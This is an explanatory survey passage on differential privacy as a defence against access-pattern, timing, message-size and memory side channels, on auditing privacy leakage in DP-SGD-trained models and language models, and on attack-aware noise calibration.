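*Foundations of differentially oblivious algorithms* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2019) proposed a weaker requirement, differential obliviousness, which applies the definition of differential privacy to a program's access pattern instead of its answers. The answers stay exact because the noise affects only when the program reads and writes and how many dummy records it adds.

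*Adore* (Qin, Jayaram and colleagues, 2022) presents a differentially oblivious version of the hospital's search. It runs in an enclave, a protected part of the processor that the operator can't look into. The program collects matching records in a private buffer and keeps a noisy running count of the matches. It writes to the output at the pace of the noisy count, so the operator can't link a write to a particular read. The output contains the real matches plus a small number of dummies, whereas a fully oblivious search has to produce an output as long as the whole table.

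### Where the weaker requirement saves work

The table shows how the work grows with n, the number of records or operations. It leaves out constant factors and the effect of the privacy budget.

| Task | No protection | Full obliviousness | Differential obliviousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by a yes-or-no field, keeping ties in order | n | n log n | n log log n |
| One operation on a priority queue with whole-number priorities | constant | log n | log n / log log n |
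| Finding a matching record when a share p of them match | 1/p | n | about 1/p |
| Joining two tables of n records each, with R matching pairs | R + n | n² | R + n log n |

The first two rows come from Guo, Hong and Li (2026), in *Differentially Oblivious Priority Queues with Sublogarithmic Cost*. A priority queue is a list from which a program repeatedly removes the most urgent item. For a million operations, log log n is only about 4, so the savings in both rows are modest. Guo and colleagues prove that no differentially oblivious queue of this kind can do better by more than a constant factor.

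The search in the third row comes from *Exploring Differential Obliviousness* (Beimel, Nissim and Zaheri, 2019). If a program checks records in random order and stops at the first match, the operator learns that the last record checked was a match. A fully oblivious program has to check on the order of n records even if all of them match, but a differentially oblivious one needs only enough checks to partly hide where it found the match.

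Differential privacy reduces work the most for joins. A join pairs every record in one table with every record in another that has the same key, such as a customer number. If all the records share one key, two tables of a million records each produce a trillion pairs, and a fully oblivious join must do that much work whatever the data. *Differentially Oblivious Database Joins* (Chu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2021) presents a join that adds only a margin to the real result. For two million real pairs, its formula gives about 44 million steps, compared with 4 million for an unprotected join, again ignoring constants.

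The margin depends on how often the most common key appears, because one new record can create that many new pairs. The formula gives about 2,500 dummy pairs if no key appears more than 100 times, but about two million, as many as the real pairs, if one key appears 100,000 times. Chu and colleagues prove that any differentially oblivious join needs a margin that grows with the frequency of the most common key.

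### Where it saves little or nothing

Differential obliviousness can't speed up every program. Beimel and colleagues point out that ORAM already hides access patterns with logarithmic overhead, so a program that has to read all its input can run faster by at most a logarithmic factor, unless its running time or output length varies. They also cite a proof by Persiano and Yeo that general-purpose memory still has a logarithmic overhead even when it only has to be differentially private. Chan and colleagues found that the speedup disappears for very strict choices of ε and δ.

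ORAM is also better suited to repeated searches. Beimel and colleagues describe a differentially oblivious search of a sorted list of n records that takes about (log n)² steps, or 400 for a million records. Answering t searches within the same total privacy budget makes each search take t times as many steps. ORAM takes about n log n steps to set up, or 20 million, but each search then takes about (log n)² steps, regardless of the number of searches. By these formulas, ORAM takes fewer total steps after roughly 200 searches.

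Fully oblivious programs designed for a single task are another alternative to differential obliviousness. *TENNOR* (2026) reports that they perform much better than general-purpose ORAM, so differential obliviousness can offer less of a performance improvement over them.

In tests with ε = 1 and δ of about one in a billion, Qin and colleagues compared their database operations with ObliDB, a fully oblivious database, and Spark SQL, which has no such protection. Their operations were up to 7.4 times faster than ObliDB but 7.8 to 105.7 times slower than Spark SQL on the two tasks for which they report that comparison. Privacy noise accounts for little of that slowdown. In most queries, copying, encrypting and decrypting data moving in and out of the enclave took more than 80% of the time. Part of the gain over ObliDB came from more efficient algorithms and from moving data in batches.

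These tests covered single operations. A full database query chains several together, and a join can turn a one-record difference in its input into a many-record difference in its output. The next operation's inputs are then no longer neighbouring, so its guarantee weakens. Qin and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for practical systems.

### Hiding who talks to whom

Encrypted messaging hides what people write but not whom they write to. Sending every encrypted message to every user would hide the recipient too, but if a million users each sent one message, that would mean a trillion deliveries. According to *Vuvuzela*, a thesis on a system of the same name, this kind of growth limited earlier systems with strong guarantees, such as Dissent, to a few thousand users.

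*Vuvuzela* (van den Hooff, Lazar and colleagues, 2015) was designed for millions of users and tens of thousands of messages per second. Two people in a conversation leave their messages at a temporary server address that only they can work out. Everyone else's software sends a dummy message to a random address, so each user sends one message per round whether or not they are talking. A chain of servers shuffles the messages to hide who sent them. An attacker who controls all but one of the servers can still count how many addresses received two messages and how many received one, so the servers add a random number of noise messages to both counts.

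One conversation changes these counts by only one or two, so the noise needed for each round doesn't depend on the number of users. Each user's share of that noise falls as more people join. But privacy loss adds up over many rounds, so the servers must add enough noise to cover a long series of conversations.

Starting a conversation used a lot of bandwidth because users had to download batches of invitations that included noise and other people's invitations. In a mailing-list discussion of a draft of the paper, one participant noted that users would send a 512-byte message every minute but download an average of 2 megabytes of invitations. Burdges (2015) replied that the downloads would happen only about every 20 minutes, which works out to about 100 kilobytes a minute. That is still about 200 times as much data as the user sends. The design also doesn't guarantee that the service stays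 available during an attack.

Karaoke, a later system by some of the same researchers, also uses differential privacy. *Metadata-private Messaging without Coordination* (2025) presents PingPong, which replaces the invitation step with private notifications so users don't have to arrange a conversation in advance.

### Hiding how long a program takes

A program can add the right noise to its answer and still leak secrets through its running time. Suppose an analyst submits a query that pauses for a minute if it finds Mr X's record. The delay reveals whether Mr X is in the data, even though the noisy answer reveals almost nothing.

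The usual defence against timing attacks is constant-time execution, which makes every run take as long as the slowest. In *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*, Ratliff and Vadhan (2024) instead add a random delay scaled to the program's timing stability, the most that one record can change its running time. The output and the running time together then satisfy differential privacy. If one record adds at most ten steps to a run of a billion, the delay only has to hide those ten steps.

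A delay can only lengthen a run, so the running time always has a small chance of revealing which dataset was used. This method therefore needs a δ above zero. It also works only for programs whose running time grows at most linearly with the size of the dataset, which excludes many programs that sort their data.

Constant-time execution avoids both limits, but only when the data holder can publish a maximum size for the dataset. If the size is secret and has no upper limit, there is no maximum running time to pad every run to. Ratliff and Vadhan (2025), in *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*, prove that some error is then unavoidable if δ is zero, because any outcome possible with one dataset must be possible with every other. If a program sometimes finishes within 50 steps on an empty dataset, it must sometimes finish within 50 steps on a billion records, after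 reading too few of them to give a useful answer.

The chance that the program has to give a useless answer depends on the computer. If the program knows the dataset's size at the start and can draw large random numbers in one step, that chance can shrink as the dataset grows. Otherwise, the developer can make the chance small, but it stays the same regardless of the dataset's size.

Ratliff and Vadhan give a method that achieves these limits. The program tests, with some randomness in the result, whether the dataset is larger than a threshold, and doubles the threshold until the result is "no". It then cuts the dataset to the estimated size if necessary and pads the calculation to take as long as the slowest run for that size. This also works for programs that sort their data. Both papers assume an idealised computer on which every instruction takes the same time, so neither guarantees protection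 against someone timing a real processor.

### Message lengths and memory at Google

Google's confidential federated compute platform calculates statistics from data on people's phones. Several protected virtual machines each count part of the data and send their encrypted counts to another, which combines them and adds noise. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design, which didn't address leaks through message sizes, memory use and timing but left them for later work.

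*Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an insider could exploit message sizes. The insider uploads fake data about apps on Android phones, then waits for one real user's record. In the paper's example, the encrypted message is 190 bytes if that user reports using Reddit on Android, but 217 bytes if the user reports using it on an iPhone. The iPhone answer is longer because it adds a new group to the counts, and the noise comes too late to hide the difference.

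Their defence pads each message by a random amount. If one person can change the length by at most Δ bytes, the padding averages about

Δ + (Δ/ε) · ln(1/(2δ))

With Δ = 50, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, that is about 480 bytes, whether the message is 10 kilobytes or 10 megabytes long. Bell-Clark and colleagues found that the overhead halved each time the number of groups doubled, from 256 to 2,048. They measured it relative to earlier versions of the software, which sent messages without padding. Nobody has measured how much less overhead this adds than padding every message to its maximum length.

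Memory use can leak the same information. A program that counts groups usually requests more memory when its table fills up, and the machine's operator can see this. An insider can therefore fill the table to just below that point and learn whether the target's record adds a new group by watching for a request. Reserving the largest table the program could need would stop the attack but waste memory. Bell-Clark and colleagues instead enlarge the table at a slightly random point before it is full. They prove that this is differentially private but have not yet built it into the platform.

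Access patterns and message timing remain open problems on the platform. For access patterns, Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest starting with a small ORAM and moving to a larger one when a noisy check finds it nearly full. The overhead would then depend on how much the program actually stores.

### Combining noise with complete hiding

*MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses both approaches to train decision trees on sensitive records inside protected hardware. To show why the training needs protection, the researchers timed a training method with ε = 0.1 in a deliberately extreme test with about three records and 30,000 trees. At a false positive rate of 0.2%, the running time alone identified 29% of the cases in which an extra record was present. The guarantee limits that figure to about 0.22% for someone who sees only the model's output.

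MammothDP hides a dataset's size by adding a random number of placeholder records, with an average of about 10,000 and a standard deviation of 5,013. Padding every dataset to a fixed size would not work, because differential privacy also has to cover datasets larger than that size. The random padding uses a privacy budget of only 0.001. It adds about 8% more records to process for a dataset of 120,000 records, but it would make the smallest dataset in the study, which has 1,300 records, almost nine times as large. The random number is negative about 2% of the time, and the software then removes real records.

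Inside the training program, Kirschte and colleagues hide the access pattern completely. The program goes through every record for every tree, including records it doesn't need, and uses arithmetic that takes the same time for all values. This constant-time code made training 1.6 to 69.4 times slower and accounted for most of MammothDP's overhead. The team considered reading only the records selected for each tree, but their privacy accounting needs a calculation for every record anyway. Training one tree on a million records takes about eight seconds.

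## How close do real attacks come to the guaranteed limit?

At ε = 8, differential privacy allows an attacker to identify nearly everyone in a training set while wrongly flagging few others. Researchers test whether this is possible in practice by attacking models. Early tests found far less leakage than the limit allows. Stronger attacks have since come close to the limit, but they require abilities that outsiders rarely have, such as inserting a specially designed record into the training data.

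### From attack results to a lower bound

In a privacy audit, the tester trains many models with a chosen record and many without it, then guesses from each model whether its training data included the record. Rearranging the two conditions that limit every attack gives two lower bounds:

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR)

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR)

The tester can only estimate the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR), so a sound audit uses the highest values consistent with the results.

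Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, audited an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 4. Their simplest attack correctly detected a target record in 1.7% of the models trained with it and wrongly detected it in 0.2% of the others. If these rates were exact, ε would have to be at least ln(8.5), or about 2.1. But with 1,000 trials of each kind, there were only 17 correct detections and two false ones, so luck could account for much of the difference. At 95% confidence, the true positive rate could be as low as about 1% and the false positive rate as high as about 0.7%, so the audit shows only that ε is at least 0.31.

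Even an attack that was right every time would have proved only that ε is at least 5.6, because 1,000 trials can't rule out a small error rate. A low audit result can therefore mean that the tester ran too few trials.

### The gap that researchers found in 2019

Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, drew attention to how far attacks fell short of the guarantee. They trained logistic regression models and neural networks with a range of privacy budgets, then ran membership inference on 10,000 training records and 10,000 records outside the training set. They measured leakage as the attacker's advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

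Jayaraman and Evans found that privacy budgets small enough to give a strong guarantee made the models useless. Useful models required larger budgets, whose guarantees they call meaningless, but the attacks still revealed relatively little. They warn that a better attack might reveal more.

The cited limit on the attacker's advantage is e^ε − 1, which exceeds 100% once ε passes 0.69 and so makes the guarantee look weaker than it is. Differential privacy places two conditions on every attack, and adding them gives a tighter limit of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), ignoring δ. This limit is 46% at ε = 1 and 99.9% at ε = 8.

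Apart from a shortage of trials, a gap between the guarantee and the measured leakage can have three causes:

- The mathematical analysis is loose, and the algorithm's true ε is smaller than the stated one.
- The attacker in the experiment has less access than the guarantee assumes.
- The attack makes poor use of the access it has.

The cause of this gap matters to developers who choose a large privacy budget and hope that the real protection is stronger than the guarantee. Carlini and colleagues, for example, argued that a language model trained with ε = 100,000 might be safe in practice. Better mathematics could eventually justify that hope if the analysis is loose, but if the attacks are poor, a better one could expose training data from models already released.

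### Giving the attacker more power

Nasr and colleagues separated these causes by giving the attacker more powers step by step. If an attacker with every power the guarantee assumes reaches the limit, the analysis can't be loose. The table gives examples from several datasets and budgets, so only comparisons within a row are exact.

| What the attacker can do | Stated ε | Lower bound from the audit |
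|---|---|---|
| Test for an ordinary record, using the finished model's outputs | 4 | 0.31 |
| Plant a designed record and see the model after every step | 2 | 0.25 |
| Redesign the planted record at every step | 2 | 0.37 |
| Insert a gradient directly into training | 1 | 0.3 |
| Insert a gradient and choose all the other training data | 4 | 3.6 |

The attacker designs an image to plant in the training data by training substitute models with the developer's settings, then altering an image until all of them label it badly. A model that labels the altered image well has probably trained on it. Attackers learned more by planting such an image than by testing for an ordinary one, and also seeing the model after every training step helped surprisingly little.

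The strongest attacker chooses training data that the untrained model already labels perfectly, so the other records contribute no gradients that could hide the planted one. The attacker also sets the learning rate to zero to keep those gradients at zero, so the model never learns. The guarantee has to cover this case even though no developer would train a model this way.

The lower bound of 3.6 is close to the stated ε of 4, so very little of the gap between real attacks and the guaranteed limit can come from loose analysis. Nasr and colleagues conclude that better accounting can no longer reduce the stated ε of DP-SGD unless it assumes a weaker attacker. Researchers have proved smaller limits for some weaker attackers.

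### Nearly reaching the limit on ordinary data

This result left open whether only contrived datasets come close to the limit. On ordinary CIFAR-10 data, the 2021 attacks had established a lower bound on ε of less than 1 for models with a stated ε of 8. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) closed most of that gap with a better statistical method.

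The attacker plants a gradient that is zero in every coordinate except one, where it equals the clipping limit. The tester checks that coordinate in each noisy update. Its value varies around the clipping limit if the update includes the planted gradient, and around zero if it doesn't.

The earlier method needed an enormous number of trials because a budget with a small δ mainly concerns very rare outcomes. Suppose an attack detects the planted gradient in 31% of the updates that contain it and in 23% of those that don't. The ratio of these rates suggests an ε of only 0.3. But if the tester knows that the noise is Gaussian, the same rates show that the planted gradient shifts the value by about a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, which corresponds to an ε of 1 at δ = 0.00001. The tester can estimate this shift from common outcomes, without waiting for rare ones.

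In one test, this approach gave an accurate estimate from 1,000 observations, whereas the earlier method needed 100 million. Every training step provides an observation, so two training runs are enough. But the estimate for the whole run assumes that the privacy accounting combines the steps correctly.

For a CIFAR-10 model, the audits gave these results:

| Stated ε | Lower bound from the audit |
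|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 13.95 |

A more cautious calculation of the statistical error gave 5.80 at ε = 8. Results were similar for shopping records and random images, which suggests that the choice of data matters little when the attacker can insert gradients and watch every step.

Nasr and colleagues then tested weaker attackers. An attacker who could only plant a training image, but still saw every training step, came close to the limit for ε below 10 on one type of network and fell well short on another. An attacker who planted one image and saw only the finished model established an ε of about 1.6 when the stated ε was 8, even after training 2,000 models. The same attack revealed less leakage in models that had learned less, and none in a model trained on random images. With NetShaper's traffic shaping, there was a similar gap between the stated privacy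 budget and what classifiers could identify.

Audits can also expose programming errors. Nasr and colleagues deliberately clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient, which is an easy mistake to make. The software still reported ε = 1.27, but the audit showed that the true value was above 35. In another test, the audit detected that too little noise had raised ε from 1.27 to 1.57, an error that older methods missed. However, the audit would probably not detect an error in how the software picks examples for each batch.

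### Attacks on the finished model

Most developers release only the finished model, and later audits of that setting make the result of 1.6 at ε = 8 less reassuring. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reviews audits from 2024 and 2025 that come within about 30% of the stated ε even though the attacker sees only the finished model. One of them uses an ordinary planted image. Much of the earlier gap therefore came from poor attacks, at least in the settings these audits covered.

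These audits measure the risk to an unusually exposed record, such as an image with the wrong label. They are less informative about a typical person, whose record resembles many others. But nobody can tell in advance how exposed a real record will be, and the records of people with rare diseases or unusual names may be more like the planted records than typical ones.

Modi and colleagues propose a filter that removes the most unusual examples during DP-SGD training, scoring each example with a privately trained model. They prove that two datasets that differ by one record still differ by only one after filtering, so the stated ε stays the same. With the filter, standard audits that plant an image and examine only the finished model give an estimated ε of about zero, and accuracy hardly changes.

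A result near zero could mean that the filtered model leaks very little, or that existing audits can't detect what it leaks. Most audits plant outliers, which the filter removes. Modi and colleagues acknowledge both explanations and call such measurements brittle. They also designed planted images to get past their own filter, and the audits still found less leakage than without the filter. An attacker who can insert gradients is harder to defend against, though a developer can prevent this by computing all the gradients and releasing only the finished model.

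Filtering could also harm the people whose records remain. Removing the most exposed records makes others more exposed, which researchers call the privacy onion effect. Modi and colleagues looked for this effect and found no other records nearly as exposed as a planted image is without the filter. They also found that filtering only mildly affected accuracy for minority groups, provided the groups were large enough or the filter removed few examples.

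### How repetition exposes secrets

Many people would worry more about a model giving out their phone number than about membership inference. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (November 2026) tested directly for this kind of leak in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four language models with one to two billion parameters on 75,000 ordinary examples, plus 800 planted email addresses and phone numbers that each appeared between one and 50 times. The attacker knew the text before each value and asked the model to complete it.

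The table shows the percentage of values that the attacker recovered, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Training method | 5 appearances | 10 appearances | 20 appearances | 50 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Ordinary | 16.4 | 64.4 | 94.7 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Clipping only | 0 | 2.2 | 38.7 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary | 46.9 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Clipping only | 5.1 | 40.8 | 93.0 | 100 |
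| Gemma 3 1B | Ordinary | 0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Clipping only | 0 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 83.3 |
| VaultGemma 1B | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 45.8 |
| VaultGemma 1B | Clipping only | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 45.0 |
| All four models | DP-SGD, ε = 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With DP-SGD, the attacker recovered none of the planted values in 9,600 attempts. Asking for ten random completions per value didn't help, and the attack also failed at ε = 3 and ε = 8.

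The guarantee doesn't explain this success for values that appeared many times. Suppose a model trained without a certain address would produce it one time in a million. At ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, including the address once can raise that chance to at most about 160 in a million. Including it twice gives a combined ε of 10 and a limit of about 2%. With five appearances, the combined ε is 25 and the guarantee no longer sets any limit below 100%. The protection at 50 appearances is therefore an experimental result, and a better attack could overturn it.

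Clipping without noise often delayed extraction but didn't prevent it. Nasr and colleagues had found the same weakness using membership inference. They audited models trained with clipping alone and found that ε was at least 23, even with a tight clipping limit.

How many times a value can appear before a model exposes it also depends on the training settings. In separate runs, Noor and colleagues used the settings that gave each model the best accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning of Gemma 3 exposed 93.6% of the values that appeared ten times, compared with 1.1% in the table. VaultGemma exposed 95.8%, so its private pretraining did not protect the data that developers added later.

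The same runs show how much accuracy the models lost. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers for sorting news stories by topic, followed by the percentage for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Random guessing would score 25% on the first task and about 33% on the second.

| Model | Ordinary | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.1 / 79.5 | 75.3 / 46.2 | 76.0 / 47.2 | 77.1 / 48.3 |
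| Gemma 2 2B | 92.6 / 87.2 | 87.1 / 78.9 | 87.2 / 79.2 | 87.4 / 79.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 91.6 / 80.6 | 85.8 / 72.0 | 86.0 / 72.4 | 86.2 / 72.9 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 90.7 / 59.9 | 82.5 / 36.3 | 83.3 / 36.7 | 83.9 / 37.7 |

Gemma 2 lost about 5 points of accuracy on news stories and 8 on the sentence task, while Llama lost up to 15 and 33. Raising ε from 3 to 8 recovered at most 2.1 points, so most of the loss came from moving from ordinary training to ε = 8. Noor and colleagues didn't test larger values of ε, which might have preserved more accuracy while still defeating these attacks.

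Noor and colleagues also found that membership inference is a poor substitute for testing extraction. One membership test distinguished planted values from unused ones almost perfectly in three of the ordinary models. But the same test did little better than chance at predicting which planted values an attacker would recover.

### Can ordinary training methods protect privacy as well?

If a large ε guarantees almost nothing, a developer who uses one is relying on experiments for evidence of privacy. Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*, argue that DP-SGD should then be compared with other defences on experimental results, and that it does worse.

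They compared it with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, and L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters. Both are standard ways to prevent overfitting, which is when a model fits its training data much better than new data. Membership inference exploits differences in a model's behaviour on training data and new data, so reducing overfitting should make the attack harder.

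The table shows their results for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Training method | Accuracy on new images | Attacker's advantage | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 67.4% | 64% | 88 seconds |
| Dropout and L2 regularisation | 71.8% | 10% | 97 seconds |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 44.0% | 9% | 64 minutes |
| DP-SGD, ε = 1 | 37.8% | 10% | 64 minutes |

Dropout and regularisation protected the training data about as well as DP-SGD in this test, while improving accuracy and adding only nine seconds. The other three classifiers showed a similar pattern, though with much smaller differences in accuracy.

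The comparison makes dropout look better than it should. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data for DP-SGD as for ordinary training, which tends to exaggerate DP-SGD's accuracy loss. In their survey of earlier work, they list 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 for Abadi and colleagues, who used a different network.

Their attack also couldn't measure small leaks. On a classifier of handwritten digits, it had an advantage of 20% at ε = 0.11, although differential privacy limits the advantage to about 6% at that budget. This is probably because they reported the best result from many attacks on many subsets of the data, and some of those will look successful by chance. The attacker's advantage also stayed roughly the same for every budget from 0.1 to more than 480. Because the test can't distinguish these budgets, it can't show that dropout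 protects people as well as DP-SGD does.

Averages also don't show how exposed the people most at risk are. Suppose an attack identifies 100 of 10,000 members with certainty and reveals nothing about the rest. Its advantage is only 1%, which suggests excellent protection even though those 100 people have none.

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested five defences that offer no formal guarantee, focusing on the most vulnerable records and using stronger attacks than earlier tests. The defences leaked about ten times as much as the earlier tests had suggested, and none could compete with a well-tuned version of DP-SGD that kept accuracy high.

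That version of DP-SGD had a privacy budget too large to guarantee anything, and its advantage was experimental. Aerni and colleagues therefore partly support the critics, but they reach the opposite conclusion about which method to use. DP-SGD probably did better partly because it limits the influence of every example, including the most unusual ones, and adds noise to mask it, whereas dropout and regularisation mainly reduce overfitting on average.

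### Leaks outside the training step

Even an exact guarantee for training may not cover the rest of the system. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) show in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that removing duplicates from the data before private training can cancel the guarantee.

Some software deletes every copy of a duplicated image from the training data. An attacker who wants to know whether a certain photograph is in the data can add a copy with the wrong label. If the photograph was already there, the software deletes the attacker's copy too, and the model never learns the wrong label. The attacker only has to check whether the model learned that label.

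Software that also removes near-duplicates allows a stronger attack. The attacker adds many altered versions of the photograph, each similar enough to the original to count as its duplicate but too different from the other versions to count as theirs. With a similarity threshold of 0.9, for example, the versions can each score 0.9 against the original and only 0.81 against one another. The software then removes all or nearly all of them if the original is present, and keeps them all if it is absent.

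One person's photograph can then change the training data by 20 records instead of one, so a budget of 1 becomes about 20. The attacker can add more versions to weaken the guarantee further. Modi and colleagues' filter avoids this problem because one record can't change which of many others remain.

Filters on a model's output create a different leak. Some systems block any answer that repeats training data word for word, so a blocked answer reveals that it contains text from that data. Debenedetti and colleagues used this to work out the cutoff date of the training data for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. They also extracted private cryptographic keys from a public language model's training data, using a method that works even if the model hasn't memorised the keys.

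Filters that detect suspicious patterns across many users' questions can reveal what other users have asked. Differentially private training can't prevent this, because those questions weren't in the training data.

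## Can the noise be set for a chosen attack without giving up differential privacy?

Developers who choose a large ε rely on experiments for evidence of privacy, but more exact mathematics can provide some of that evidence instead. According to *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024), developers usually pick an ε between 2 and 10 by convention, add enough noise to satisfy it, and only then work out which attacks it rules out. The paper's method reverses this order. The developer decides how much success an attacker may have, then finds the least noise that keeps every attack below that level. The algorithm is still DP-SGD or the Gaussian mechanism, and it still satisfies differential privacy.

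### The trade-off curve

An attacker who requires stronger evidence before calling someone a member makes fewer false positives but misses more members. The algorithm's trade-off curve, written f, gives the lowest false negative rate that any attack can reach at each false positive rate. This curve fully describes the algorithm's protection against membership inference.

If a Gaussian mechanism's noise has a standard deviation equal to the sensitivity, then in the worst case the published number comes from one of two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, and the attacker has to decide which. The attacker's best strategy is to choose a threshold and guess "member" whenever the number is above it. With a threshold halfway between the centres, the attacker correctly identifies 69.1% of members and mistakes 30.9% of non-members for members. The difference, 38.3 percentage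 points, is the largest advantage any attacker can have.

If the centres are μ standard deviations apart, the curve is

f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where α is the false positive rate and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Here μ is 1.

The same mechanism looks much weaker when judged by its privacy budget. An exact formula in Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, gives ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 0.00001. Those two values alone allow an attacker's advantage as high as about 97.5%.

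| Attack on the Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1 | Limit from ε ≈ 4.4 and δ = 0.00001 | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| Members found at 0.1% false positives | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| Members found at 1% false positives | 80% | 9.2% |
| Members found at 10% false positives | 98.9% | 38.9% |
| Largest advantage | 97.5% | 38.3% |

Both columns give valid limits. The looser limit also has to hold for other mechanisms with the same ε and δ, such as a coin survey in which respondents tell the truth 98.8% of the time. An attacker's actual advantage against that survey is 97.5%.

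The Gaussian mechanism also satisfies many other pairs, including ε = 2 with δ = 0.021 and ε = 0 with δ = 0.383. The last would be a very weak guarantee on its own, but it limits the advantage to 38.3%. A developer who publishes only one pair omits the limits that the others provide.

A single (ε, δ) pair also overstates the risk for trained models. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) examined a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ε = 8. Under its training settings, an attacker with a 10% false positive rate can find at most 61% of members, whereas the pair alone would allow more than 99.9%. Ranking mechanisms by ε can also mislead. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ protects people better than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

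Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting μ instead. They found that it describes DP-SGD almost perfectly when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. It doesn't suit every method. For example, nobody has yet worked out the trade-off curves for smooth sensitivity or propose-test-release.

### Starting from the attack

Attack-aware calibration finds the noise level by searching. The software picks a level, computes the trade-off curve, checks it against the target, and raises or lowers the noise until the curve just meets the target. For DP-SGD with 10,000 steps, the search takes about a minute.

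Suppose a data holder will tolerate an attacker's advantage of 15%. If they calculate the noise from a single (ε, δ) pair with δ = 0.00001, they need ε = 0.3. If they use the exact curve instead, about a quarter as much Gaussian noise is enough, and the release has an ε of about 1.5 at the same δ. The method therefore reduces noise by accepting a larger ε, so it does not help a data holder who had already chosen ε = 1.5 for other reasons.

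Kulynych and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning GPT-2 to tell positive from negative sentences and by training a CIFAR-10 classifier. At a false positive rate of 1%, 5% or 10%, they fixed the share of members an attacker may find and compared the accuracy of models with equal risk. Direct calibration improved accuracy in both tasks, by up to 18.3 percentage points for GPT-2. In simulations, it cut the noise by up to half.

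Calibrating to the advantage reduces the noise even more, by up to a factor of 3.5 in their simulations, but it can be dangerous. A program that publishes someone's full record 15% of the time, and otherwise publishes nothing, gives an attacker an advantage of only 15%. Every accusation based on a published record is correct, so the attacker finds 15% of members with no false positives. Kulynych and colleagues calculate that, at a 10% false-positive rate, a target advantage of 50% could raise the share of members an attacker finds by 30 percentage points compared with standard calibration. The increase is much smaller for Gaussian noise.

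They therefore advise developers to limit the true positive rate at a low false positive rate and to keep a very small δ for any program that can fail completely. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) offers a formula that replaces the search for a noise level in one version of DP-SGD, but the formula controls only the advantage.

Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, improved the privacy accounting of AIM, a leading method for generating synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the statistics of real ones). The gain depended heavily on the privacy target. Error fell by an average of 3% at the same ε and δ, while utility on a standard census dataset improved by 51% when they calibrated the noise directly to a fixed attacker advantage.

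### One limit for several attacks

Many data holders worry less about membership than about what an attacker could learn from a record. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) uses the trade-off curve to limit the success of three further attacks. The attacker may try to single someone out with a description that fits only that person's record, infer a missing attribute, or reconstruct the record. In each case, the attacker knows every other record, and the baseline is the attacker's best chance of success without seeing the release.

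Suppose first that the algorithm ran without the target's record. Its output then gives the attacker no help with that record, so a guess succeeds no more often than the baseline. Now suppose the record was included. A correct guess is an event like any other, and the trade-off curve limits how much more likely one record can make it. Therefore

success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

This is the true positive rate of the best membership attack whose false positive rate equals the baseline. With μ = 1, an attacker choosing among 100 equally likely values can raise the chance of success from 1% to at most 9.2%. With 10,000 values, it rises from 0.01% to at most 0.33%. For a yes-or-no secret with even odds, it rises from 50% to at most 84%. The gain is at most 38.3 percentage points for any baseline.

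Kulynych and colleagues again fine-tuned GPT-2 on the sentence-classification task from their 2024 paper, this time allowing reconstruction success to rise by at most 15 percentage points from any baseline. Their limit required about 20% less noise than an earlier analysis based on Rényi differential privacy, another way to track privacy loss, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%. The task has only two answers, so the model with more noise was barely better than guessing. The same reduction in noise would probably matter less where both models already work well. Because both papers use the same task, their gains of about 18 points can't be added together.

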